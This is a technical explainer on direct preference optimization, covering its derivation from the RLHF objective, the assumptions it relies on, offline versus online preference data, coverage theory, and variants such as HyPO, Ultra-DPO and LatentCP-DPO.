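# The limits of direct preference optimization: comparison data, long horizons and interaction

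## How RLHF and DPO learn from comparisons

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example is a prompt with two responses, one of which a person or another model has judged better. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers had used to turn raw language models into assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. RLHF first uses the same kind of comparisons to fit a separate model that scores responses, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to earn high scores. DPO needs neither the scoring model nor the reinforcement learning.

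That saving mattered in 2023. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert recalls that many groups were then struggling to build open replications of the RLHF pipeline, and that people took several months after the DPO paper appeared to find data and settings that made the method work. Developers of open models still use DPO. Lambert's examples from late 2025 include Olmo 3, which was trained with DPO on reasoning traces, and Liquid AI's LFM2, which was trained with a variant of DPO before a final round of reinforcement learning.

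A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore assigns a probability π(*y* | *x*) to every possible response *y* to a prompt *x*. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns such probabilities is called a policy, and both RLHF and DPO treat the language model as one.

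### The RLHF pipeline

Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect example responses and train the model to imitate them by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

where θ stands for the model's adjustable weights and 𝔼 for an average, here over the examples. The result can follow instructions, and a frozen copy of it normally serves as the reference model, π_ref, from which later training is not meant to stray far.

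The next step is to collect preference pairs. The SFT model produces two responses to the same prompt, and a labeler picks the better one. The usual notation is *y_w* for the chosen response (the winner) and *y_l* for the rejected one (the loser).

To turn such choices into scores, RLHF relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score *r\**, and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

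$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A response has a 50% chance of being preferred over another with the same score, a 73% chance if its score is higher by 1, and an 88% chance if its score is higher by 2. Adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, and the derivation of DPO relies on this fact.

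Developers then fit a reward model *r_φ*, typically the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, by making the observed choices as probable as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{R}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

In the last stage the policy writes responses of its own, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward higher scores. The objective is

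$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model. KL divergence measures this movement as the average of log[π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)] over responses sampled from the policy, and the constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy could start producing text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Because text consists of discrete tokens, the average score cannot simply be differentiated with respect to the policy's weights. Most published comparisons with DPO use proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that samples responses, scores them and makes small, limited updates. PPO also requires another network, the critic,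 to estimate how well a partly written response will score.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT from GPT-3. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO, and hired 40 contractors to label data. Developers can repeat the reward modeling and PPO stages, collecting new comparisons on the improved policy, but most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from its supervised models and only some from the PPO policies. So even in RLHF, the human judgments are largely about earlier models' responses, while PPO generates new responses for the reward model to score.

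### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

The DPO derivation begins with the objective above and asks what policy would maximize it if one could choose any probabilities at all. Take a single prompt and any score function *r*, and write *h_π*(*x*, *y*) for the log-ratio log[π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)]. The KL divergence is the average of this log-ratio over the policy's own responses, so the objective becomes

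$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\,r(x,y) - \beta\,h_{\pi}(x,y)\,\big].$$

Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum without changing which policy attains it:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\,h_{\pi}(x,y) - r(x,y)/\beta\,\big].$$

Now define a new distribution, which takes the reference model and multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows with its score:

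$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The partition function *Z*(*x*) is there only to make the probabilities add up to 1. In terms of π\*, the quantity to minimize becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big) - \log Z(x).$$

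*Z*(*x*) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π\*. A smaller β makes this policy favor higher-scoring responses more strongly. If the reference model finds two responses equally likely and their scores differ by 0.2, the optimal policy makes the better one about 7.4 times as likely when β = 0.1, but only about 1.2 times as likely when β = 1.

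This solution was known before DPO, and by itself it is of little practical use, because *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every possible response. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, according to Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. At that size there are more than 10^510 sequences of just 100 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues' step was to run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

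$$r(x,y) = \beta\,h_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both carry the same term β log *Z*(*x*), and subtraction removes it:

$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l) = \beta\,h_{\pi^*}(x,y_w) - \beta\,h_{\pi^*}(x,y_l).$$

Everything on the right comes from probabilities that a language model can report. Put the trainable policy π_θ in the place of π\*, substitute the difference into the reward model's loss, and the DPO loss follows:

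$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w) - \beta\,h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l)\Big)\Big].$$

The quantity β log[π_θ(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)] now replaces the reward model's score. It is called the implicit reward, written *r̂*, and the subtitle of the 2023 paper, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to it.

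Differentiating the loss gives the direction in which training moves the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The last bracket pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down. The factor in front of it is a weight between 0 and 1. It starts at one half, when policy and reference are the same, approaches 1 for pairs that the implicit reward puts badly in the wrong order, and shrinks toward 0 for pairs it already separates well. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate. (Their appendix prints the two terms inside σ in reverse order. The main text has the form above, which Lambert also derives.)

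### One pair worked through

This example uses one preference pair and β = 0.1, the default in the 2023 paper. Before training, the policy and reference agree, so both log-ratios are 0, the margin inside σ is 0, and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Suppose training then raises the chosen response's log-ratio by 2, making that response about 7.4 times as likely as before, and lowers the rejected response's log-ratio by 3, making it about a twentieth as likely. The margin is now 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, and the loss is −log σ(0.5) = 0.474.

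Suppose instead that the log-ratios have changed by −1 and −6. The chosen response has lost almost two thirds of its probability and the rejected one nearly all of it. The margin is 0.1 × (−1 − (−6)) = 0.5, so the loss is again 0.474 and the weight in the gradient is also the same. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it doesn't favor the first outcome over the second. In practice, the probability of chosen responses often falls.

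The loss also measures each response's probability relative to the reference model, without directly comparing the probabilities of the two responses. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, stress that a policy can classify a pair correctly in DPO's sense and still be more likely to produce the rejected response. Suppose the reference model made the rejected response e^8 (about 3,000) times as likely as the chosen one. After a shift of 5 in the log-ratio toward the chosen response, the rejected response is still about 20 times as likely, but the loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.474, as before.

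*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses cases like this to argue that DPO matches RLHF only if the reference model is good enough for the RLHF optimum to favor the chosen response in every pair. Otherwise, the paper argues, DPO optimizes advantage over the reference model instead of agreement with human preferences. DPO can indeed favor the rejected response when the reference model is poor, but the algebra above holds without the paper's condition. If the true scores in the example differ by 0.5, the RLHF optimum with β = 0.1 also shifts the log-ratio by exactly 5 and still favors the rejected response, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. This happens in both methods because both penalize departure from a poor reference model. A smaller β or a better SFT model would help either one.

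### What the derivation takes for granted

The claim that DPO solves the RLHF problem holds under five assumptions.

The labels must follow the Bradley-Terry model, which requires more than a consistent ranking. If labelers prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, they must prefer A to C 88% of the time. If the true figure is 75%, the ranking A, B, C is still consistent, but no set of scores reproduces all three percentages. Wills and colleagues state the general condition: for any three responses, the log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A must sum to zero. They prove that when this condition fails, a larger network cannot fix the misfit. RLHF's reward model has the same form and so the same limit. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two approximations in RLHF: converting comparisons into single scores, and relying on a reward model to generalize to new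 responses. It says that DPO keeps the first and removes the second. The removal is only partial, because a policy trained by DPO also produces responses that appeared in no pair, so the policy has to generalize instead of the reward model.

The pairs must come from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues' recipe starts by sampling both responses from it, and they recommend using the SFT model that produced the pairs as the reference whenever it is available. People who reuse public datasets often don't have that model. In that case, they recommend fine-tuning a substitute on the chosen responses alone, which "helps mitigate the distribution shift between the true reference distribution" and the substitute. This is only a partial fix, because the training does nothing to match the source of the rejected responses.

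The 2023 paper already departed from the recipe in two of its three experiments. Only the experiment on the sentiment of film reviews met the condition exactly. The SFT model wrote four completions for each of 25,000 openings, and a classifier ranked them to give six pairs per opening. The summarization pairs came from a different, similarly trained model. The dialogue pairs came from an unknown model, so the paper used the stand-in. The performance results still looked good, but the paper left open how a DPO policy generalizes out of distribution compared with a policy trained with a separate reward model. Early tests suggested that it did about as well as PPO, and Rafailov and colleagues called for a more comprehensive study.

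The dataset must also contain enough pairs, because the derivation uses true preference probabilities and the dataset holds only labels sampled from them. When a pair has a single label, the observed preference rate is 100%, so the best-fitting margin is infinite and the loss on that pair falls whenever training widens the margin. A reward model fitted to the same label can overfit in the same way, but DPO computes the margin from the policy's own probabilities, so overfitting changes the policy directly.

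The policy class, the set of probability distributions that the network can express, must contain the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues proved that the implicit reward can represent any score function, up to an amount that depends only on the prompt, provided that the policy can be any distribution. A real network can express only some distributions. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a case with three responses and a restricted policy in which DPO, given unlimited Bradley-Terry data, ends with a lower expected reward than the policy it started from. RLHF with an accurate reward model would have raised the expected reward. DPO's result depended on how often each pair appeared in the dataset, and it learned the right ordering when the first two responses were compared far more often than the other pairs. Unlike the Bradley-Terry problem, this problem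 is specific to DPO. RLHF can learn the scores with one network and then search for the best policy that another network can express, whereas DPO uses one network for both.

Finally, each prompt gets only one response. The score applies to the complete response, and the objective has no term for what a user might write next or what a tool might return. In the 2023 paper's dialogue data, for example, each of the 170,000 transcripts ends in a pair of alternative replies, and all the earlier turns are part of the prompt.

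Even when these conditions hold on the pairs in the dataset, the two methods can produce policies that differ on other responses. The formula for π\* determines the probability of every response, while the DPO loss involves only the responses that someone compared. Zeng and colleagues describe this as a dropped constraint, because when the data has such gaps, every policy that solves the RLHF problem also minimizes the DPO loss, but so do other policies. They conclude that the methods are not equivalent in general.

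### Offline and online DPO

The original DPO method is offline. The comparison pairs exist before training starts, and nothing the policy does afterwards changes them. "DPO" without a qualifier usually means this form, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) classifies the 2023 paper as offline.

The loss does not require this, however. Online DPO applies the same formula to pairs the current policy has just produced. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the loop: sample several responses to each prompt, score them all with a reward model, take the highest-scoring as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected, make a DPO update, and sample again. Where answers are right or wrong, as in mathematics, a program that checks them can replace the reward model. Online DPO loses part of DPO's original advantage because a reward model or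 program must judge responses throughout training, but it still doesn't need PPO's critic.

On-policy data need not be online, because "on-policy" describes where responses come from, not when they are generated. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) counts pairs as on-policy if the model in training, or a recent checkpoint of it, produced them. Developers can generate a batch of such pairs in advance, label it once, and then train offline. This avoids running a judge inside the training loop, but the pairs become less representative of the model's current responses as training changes it.

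The schedule can make a large difference. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with the DPO loss and varied how often the copy that writes the responses received the latest weights. The same reward model ranked the responses in every condition. On AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following in which another model judges the answers, the starting model had a length-adjusted win rate of 27.3%. Offline DPO, with all responses written by the starting model, reached 53.2%. Refreshing the copy every ten updates raised the win rate to 81.6%, and refreshing it at every update raised it to 83.1%. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt, reached 75.2% with the same reward model. A second judge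 gave lower win rates but put the methods in the same order. Some configurations also updated the reference model during training, so the schedule was not quite the only thing that changed.

Much of the dispute over DPO and RLHF is therefore about the source of the data. A test of PPO against offline DPO changes both the formula and the source of the responses, so when offline DPO loses, the result alone doesn't show which change was responsible. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment, online DPO beat offline DPO by 30 points and GRPO by 8. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) also reports that on-policy DPO outperforms off-policy DPO.

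## Which responses the comparisons must cover

The DPO loss involves only the compared responses, but training also changes the probability of every other response because the same network produces them all. How much this matters depends on coverage, which is how well the responses in the dataset represent those the trained policy might produce.

### Global and local coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use coverage to compare DPO with RLHF. Let μ(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the source of the dataset produces response *y* to prompt *x*. The source covers a policy π with constant *C* if

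$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)} \le C \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and response } y.$$

With *C* = 10, no response is more than ten times as likely under the policy as under the source. If the policy sometimes produces a response that the source never produces, no finite *C* is large enough.

A large dataset can have poor coverage. A million comparisons of the same two answers contain no information about a third answer. Adding prompts doesn't help if each new prompt comes with two nearly identical answers. High quality can even hurt, because if both answers in every pair are excellent, the data contain no evidence against the bad answers that the policy might start to write.

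Song and colleagues take the reference model as the source, as in the original DPO recipe. Global coverage then means that a single constant, *C*_glo, bounds the ratio π/π_ref for every policy considered. If every possible policy is considered, one of them always writes the response that is least likely under the reference model, so every response needs a reference probability of at least 1/*C*_glo. Llama 3's vocabulary allows more than 10^510 sequences of 100 tokens, so at least one must have a probability below 10^−510, which puts *C*_glo above 10^510. Global coverage holds formally because a language model gives every sequence a nonzero probability, but with a constant this large it guarantees nothing. It is a useful condition only when the network's structure rules out most policies.

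Local coverage applies only to policies near the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]\le\varepsilon \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_\varepsilon.$$

The local constant *C*_ε is never larger than *C*_glo and can be much smaller. But it can be large even when the KL divergence is small, because KL is an average of log-ratios. If a policy writes one response 10% of the time, and that response is e^50 times as likely as under the reference model, the KL divergence can still be below 5, because the log-ratio of 50 has a weight of only one tenth. Song and colleagues therefore have to assume that *C*_ε is reasonably small.

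### Why offline DPO needs the stronger condition

Song and colleagues judge both methods by the RLHF objective, computed with the true scores. They suppose that DPO has learned the scores well on the reference model's responses, with a mean squared error of ε_dpo. Under global coverage, the DPO policy falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times

$$C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{dpo}}}.$$

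The factor *C*_glo appears because training controls the error on the reference model's responses, while performance depends on the error on responses from the DPO policy and the optimal policy. A larger dataset can reduce ε_dpo, but *C*_glo multiplies whatever error remains. If *C*_glo is ten times as large, the squared error must be a hundred times smaller to give the same guarantee.

The guarantee does not hold without global coverage. The proof uses three responses, *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃, of which the reference model produces only the first two. Suppose β = 0.1 and DPO recovers scores for *y*₁ and *y*₂ that are each only 0.01 too low. Each response then has e^−0.1, or 90.5%, of the probability it should have. The remaining 9.5% goes to *y*₃, which makes the KL divergence infinite because the reference model never produces *y*₃. The errors don't change the DPO loss, because they are equal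 and cancel in the margin between *y*₁ and *y*₂.

RLHF avoids this outcome if the reward model's scores stay within a fixed range, from −*R′* to *R′*. The reference model is itself a candidate policy, with a KL divergence of zero, so the RLHF optimum must do at least as well. It can gain at most 2*R′* in average score, and this gain must pay for the KL penalty:

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le 2R' \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le \frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

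The policy therefore stays in a region where local coverage is enough, and its shortfall is at most proportional to *C*_ε times the square root of the reward model's error, with ε = 2*R′*/β. In practice this works because PPO computes the KL penalty on responses from the current policy. If the policy starts generating *y*₃, *y*₃ appears in the samples and the penalty grows. DPO's loss also contains the reference model, but evaluates the log-ratio only at responses in the dataset.

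The theorem assumes that RLHF's reward is bounded but doesn't assume the same of DPO's implicit reward. A reward model that assigned *y*₃ an unlimited score would make RLHF fail in the same way, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. They defend the difference by pointing out that developers routinely clip or normalize rewards, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no natural bound. The theorem's limit on RLHF's KL divergence can also be loose. With scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, it allows a divergence of 20, which leaves room for a policy very different from the reference policy.

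Fresh samples also can't supply missing judgments, because RLHF's reward model learns from the same fixed comparisons. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* derives a lower bound on the worst-case error of learning from comparisons sampled only from the starting policy. The bound is the ordinary statistical error multiplied by a coverage factor, which reflects how rarely the starting policy produces an informative response. In Song and colleagues' theorem, RLHF's advantage comes from keeping to responses that its reward model scores more reliably.

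### Three responses and one comparison

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result without a coverage constant. Every policy that RLHF can reach from a dataset also minimizes the DPO loss on that dataset, but the DPO loss has other minimizers that RLHF cannot reach. The first claim follows from the DPO derivation, because the optimal policy for the best-fitting reward model also minimizes the DPO loss. This is true even of RLHF policies that exploit mistakes in the reward model, so DPO can reach any bad solution that RLHF can, as well as bad solutions that RLHF cannot.

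An example proves the second half. The reference model writes *y*₁ and *y*₂ with probability 0.5 each and never writes *y*₃. The dataset contains one pair, in which *y*₁ beats *y*₂. If the trained policy gives *y*₁ probability *a* and *y*₂ probability *b*, the DPO loss is

$$\log\!\big(1+(b/a)^{\beta}\big).$$

This reaches its minimum of zero whenever *b* = 0 and *a* is positive. A policy with probabilities 0.1, 0 and 0.9 therefore fits the data perfectly but produces the unseen response 90% of the time. RLHF would give *y*₁ a probability of 1, because its solution multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor, so a response with a reference probability of zero stays at zero.

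Song and colleagues object that constructions like this rely on deterministic preferences, which imply an unbounded difference in scores, but the problem also occurs when the difference is bounded. If people preferred *y*₁ to *y*₂ 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 1, the DPO loss with β = 1 would be minimized when *y*₁ is e times as likely as *y*₂. Probabilities of 0.073 for *y*₁, 0.027 for *y*₂ and 0.9 for *y*₃ satisfy this. The comparisons determine only the ratio between *y*₁ and *y*₂, so they leave the probability of *y*₃ undetermined.

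A more serious weakness is that the reference model gives a response zero probability, which a real language model never does for a possible response. Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 instead. The DPO loss is the same function as before, so DPO is still free to favor *y*₃. RLHF can now favor it too, depending on how the reward model scores *y*₃, which nobody compared. The table assumes that *y*₂ scores low enough to be negligible.

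| Policy | *y*₁ | *y*₂ | *y*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% |
| One policy that minimizes the DPO loss | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| RLHF, *y*₃ scored the same as *y*₁ | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| RLHF, *y*₃ scored 0.5 above *y*₁, β = 0.1 | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| RLHF, *y*₃ scored 0.5 above *y*₁, β = 1 | 97% | 0% | 3% |

The figures come from the formula for the optimal policy. When *y*₃ scores 0.5 too high, the odds of *y*₃ against *y*₁ are (0.01/0.495) × e^(0.5/β), which is about 3 when β = 0.1 and 0.033 when β = 1. In this example, *y*₃ overtakes *y*₁ once the reward model overrates it by 3.9β, or 0.39 when β = 0.1. The error needed is larger for rarer responses, but it grows only with the logarithm of their rarity. If the reference model wrote *y*₃ once in a million times, an error of about 1.3 would be enough at β = 0.1. A larger β protects against such errors, but it also stops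 the policy from using real improvements. If *y*₃ were actually better by 0.5, the policy with β = 1 would still write it only 3% of the time.

So the KL penalty protects RLHF only while the reward model is roughly right about uncompared responses. DPO lacks even that protection.

Neither theorem shows that training will reach the bad policy. Suppose each of the three responses has its own adjustable score (a logit), and a softmax converts the scores to probabilities. Each DPO update then raises the score of *y*₁, lowers that of *y*₂ by the same amount and leaves that of *y*₃ unchanged. If the probabilities of *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃ start at 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, plain gradient descent makes *y*₃ even rarer. If they start at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the same updates first raise the probability of *y*₃ to about 0.15, because the rejected response loses probability faster than the chosen one gains it.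 In a language model, the scores also depend on shared weights, so an update can change the score of *y*₃ directly.

### What happens to unseen responses in experiments

Xu and colleagues tested the theorem on an artificial problem with eight prompts and eight possible responses to each, using small neural networks for the policy and the reward model. Each prompt had a known best response, and the preference dataset covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of several responses outside the dataset above the reference model's, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some of these responses, but PPO still gave them low probability and learned the best response to each prompt, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty. The experiment shows that the predicted failure can occur under ordinary training. It is too small to estimate how often a large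 language model would fail in the same way, and the reward model's errors happened to be small enough for the penalty to contain them.

Generalization can also help when the comparisons leave out a good response. Song and colleagues created 100 responses, described each with 16 numerical features, and made the true score a weighted sum of those features. They sampled 10,000 preference pairs from the first 50 responses, which did not include the best of the 100. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning still raised the probability of that best response. The 50 compared responses varied along all 16 features, so the comparisons contained enough information to learn every weight.

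The second experiment removed the features, so that learning about one response revealed nothing about another. There were 500 responses, and the 10,000 pairs came from the first 250. DPO raised the average probability of the other 250, even though the comparisons contained no information about their scores. Together, the two experiments suggest that the comparisons need not cover every response, but they must vary in the features that determine quality, and the network must represent those features in a way that carries over to new responses. This form of coverage is hard to check before training a real language model, because nobody can identify the relevant features by inspecting the dataset.

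In a more recent experiment with real preference data, *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained policies on HH-RLHF, a dataset of 170,000 human comparisons of assistant replies, and let them move different distances from the reference model, measured by KL divergence. As the divergence grew, DPO kept improving at predicting human choices on held-out pairs, but its win rate against the reference model rose and then fell. Under RLHF with GRPO in place of PPO, the reward and the win rate rose together over the range tested. At low KL divergence, DPO had a higher win rate than RLHF at the same divergence.

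Poor coverage would produce this pattern. DPO does well near its training data and worse farther away, and accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't reveal the decline because those pairs come from the same source as the training data. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of coverage, since GRPO also used a separate reward model and a different training algorithm.

### Measuring KL on fresh samples

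Song and colleagues' remedy is to put the missing penalty back. Their hybrid method, HyPO, minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where λ sets the strength of the extra term. The DPO loss uses the fixed pairs. For the KL term, the current policy writes new responses, and the method compares their probabilities under the policy and the reference model. Nobody labels the new responses, so HyPO needs neither a reward model nor a critic, though it does have to generate text during training.

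In the three-response example, a small λ would select a policy with probabilities close to 98%, 0% and 2%. This policy has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model among all policies that never produce *y*₂. HyPO thus keeps the reference model's proportions between responses that the comparisons don't rank. It stops the probability of *y*₃ from growing without evidence, but it can't identify *y*₃ as better.

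Song and colleagues compared HyPO with DPO on summarizing Reddit posts, using two sizes of the Pythia language model and GPT-4 as the judge. With 1.4 billion parameters, the win rate was 46.4% for HyPO and 42.2% for DPO, and KL divergence from the reference model was 27.1 for HyPO and 44.9 for DPO. With 2.8 billion parameters, the win rate was 50.5% for HyPO and 44.4% for DPO, and KL divergence was 49.0 for HyPO and 69.0 for DPO. HyPO also stayed closer to the reference model than DPO did when they trained the larger model for five passes over the data instead of one.

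The gains were smaller on general chat. DPO raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 26.0% to 28.4%, while HyPO raised it from the same starting point to 30.7%. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored out of 10, DPO lowered the model's average from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. These runs trained only the last four layers of the network because computing power was limited.

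HyPO's win rate on summaries remained below published results for PPO. Song and colleagues conclude that their theory may not explain all of online RLHF's advantage, and suggest that a separate reward model may generalize better. Other experiments also give reason to doubt that coverage is the main cause of the gap.

Ultra-DPO, the method that He and colleagues propose, likewise combines fixed pairs with unlabeled responses from the current policy, but it usually pushes in the opposite direction. It treats DPO's implicit reward as a score for the new responses and applies a separate KL penalty. With β₁ as the constant in the DPO loss, β₂ as the strength of the new penalty, and *h* as the log-ratio of policy to reference probability, the extra term changes the weights in the direction

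$$\lambda\,(\beta_1-\beta_2)\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[h_{\pi_\theta}(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

When β₂ is larger than β₁, this term pulls the policy back toward the reference model, as HyPO does. When β₂ is smaller, the term reinforces the responses whose probability has already risen most. He and colleagues found that setting β₂ below β₁ worked better. With β₁ fixed at 0.05, β₂ values of 0.05 or more held the policy too close to the reference model and gave low win rates. Lowering β₂ improved the results until it approached zero, when KL divergence rose sharply and the win rate fell.

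The main comparison used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. On HH-RLHF, Ultra-DPO beat the SFT model's responses 87.8% of the time, compared with 84.3% for offline DPO, 81.7% for online DPO, 81.6% for GRPO and 80.9% for PPO. When trained on UltraFeedback, a set of about 64,000 preference pairs, Ultra-DPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 77.9% on AlpacaEval, compared with 68.7% for offline DPO and 73.3% for GRPO. When trained on half of the HH-RLHF labels, it had a higher win rate than any of the offline methods trained on all of them.

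Drift away from the data does not easily explain, on its own, why both HyPO and Ultra-DPO succeed. However, the two sets of experiments used different models and shared only one dataset, UltraFeedback, and Ultra-DPO worked best with some KL penalty still in place. In He and colleagues' experiments, the implicit reward was evidently accurate enough on new responses to be worth following for a while. If the implicit reward is wrong about new responses, the extra term reinforces the mistake. He and colleagues warn that the method cannot fully compensate for preference data that are too sparse or unrepresentative.

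### Pessimistic and robust variants

Pessimism is the standard response to poor coverage in offline reinforcement learning. An online learner that overrates an unfamiliar action will try it and correct the estimate, but an offline learner has no way to make that correction. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how pessimistic algorithms therefore subtract a penalty from each estimated value in proportion to its uncertainty, which lowers the values of poorly covered actions. In the three-response example, a pessimistic reward model would give *y*₃ a lower reward because it appears in no comparisons, so the policy would avoid *y*₃ even if it were excellent.

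A pessimistic learner needs less coverage. The data must cover only the choices that the best policy would make, a condition that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls single-policy concentrability. Responses that the best policy would never write can be missing, since the penalty for poorly covered responses keeps the learner away from them. Song and colleagues cite earlier work showing that explicit pessimism makes this weaker condition sufficient for learning from preferences, but the algorithm in that work requires too much computation for language models. They suspect that the ordinary KL penalty is not pessimistic enough for this condition to suffice, because the average divergence can be small even when the probability of one response increases enormously.

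Practical versions for DPO are more modest. *LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) first trains a trial policy by ordinary DPO on part of the labeled data, then uses another part to measure how often that policy's confident predictions are wrong. For each new pair of responses, the method checks whether the evidence supports one preference or leaves both plausible. If both are plausible, the objective favors a margin of zero, which keeps the ratio of the two responses' probabilities the same as in the reference model. If only one is plausible, the objective still limits the margin, whereas ordinary DPO has no such limit when a pair has a single label. With the settings of one experiment, the best margin corresponds to an 86.7% chance that the favored response wins.

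LatentCP-DPO's gains over DPO were mostly small. On Nectar, a dataset with several ranked responses per prompt, it predicted 66.6% of pairwise preferences correctly, compared with 66.5% for DPO. For the same target reliability, its set of plausible rankings was 2.78% smaller on average. The difference was clearer when Liu and colleagues flipped 20% of the training labels in another dataset. Between the fourth and eighth training passes, DPO's accuracy on correct test labels fell from 57.1% to 54.1%, while LatentCP-DPO's stayed near 57.4%.

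Liu and colleagues also prove that LatentCP-DPO's conservative treatment of uncertain comparisons can leave a bias that doesn't disappear as more unlabeled pairs arrive. The method still needs coverage. Its performance guarantee contains a factor for how well errors on the compared pairs predict errors on the responses that the policies would generate, and the guarantee fails if that factor is infinite. The method addresses uncertainty about comparisons between listed responses, not the absence of a response from every pair.

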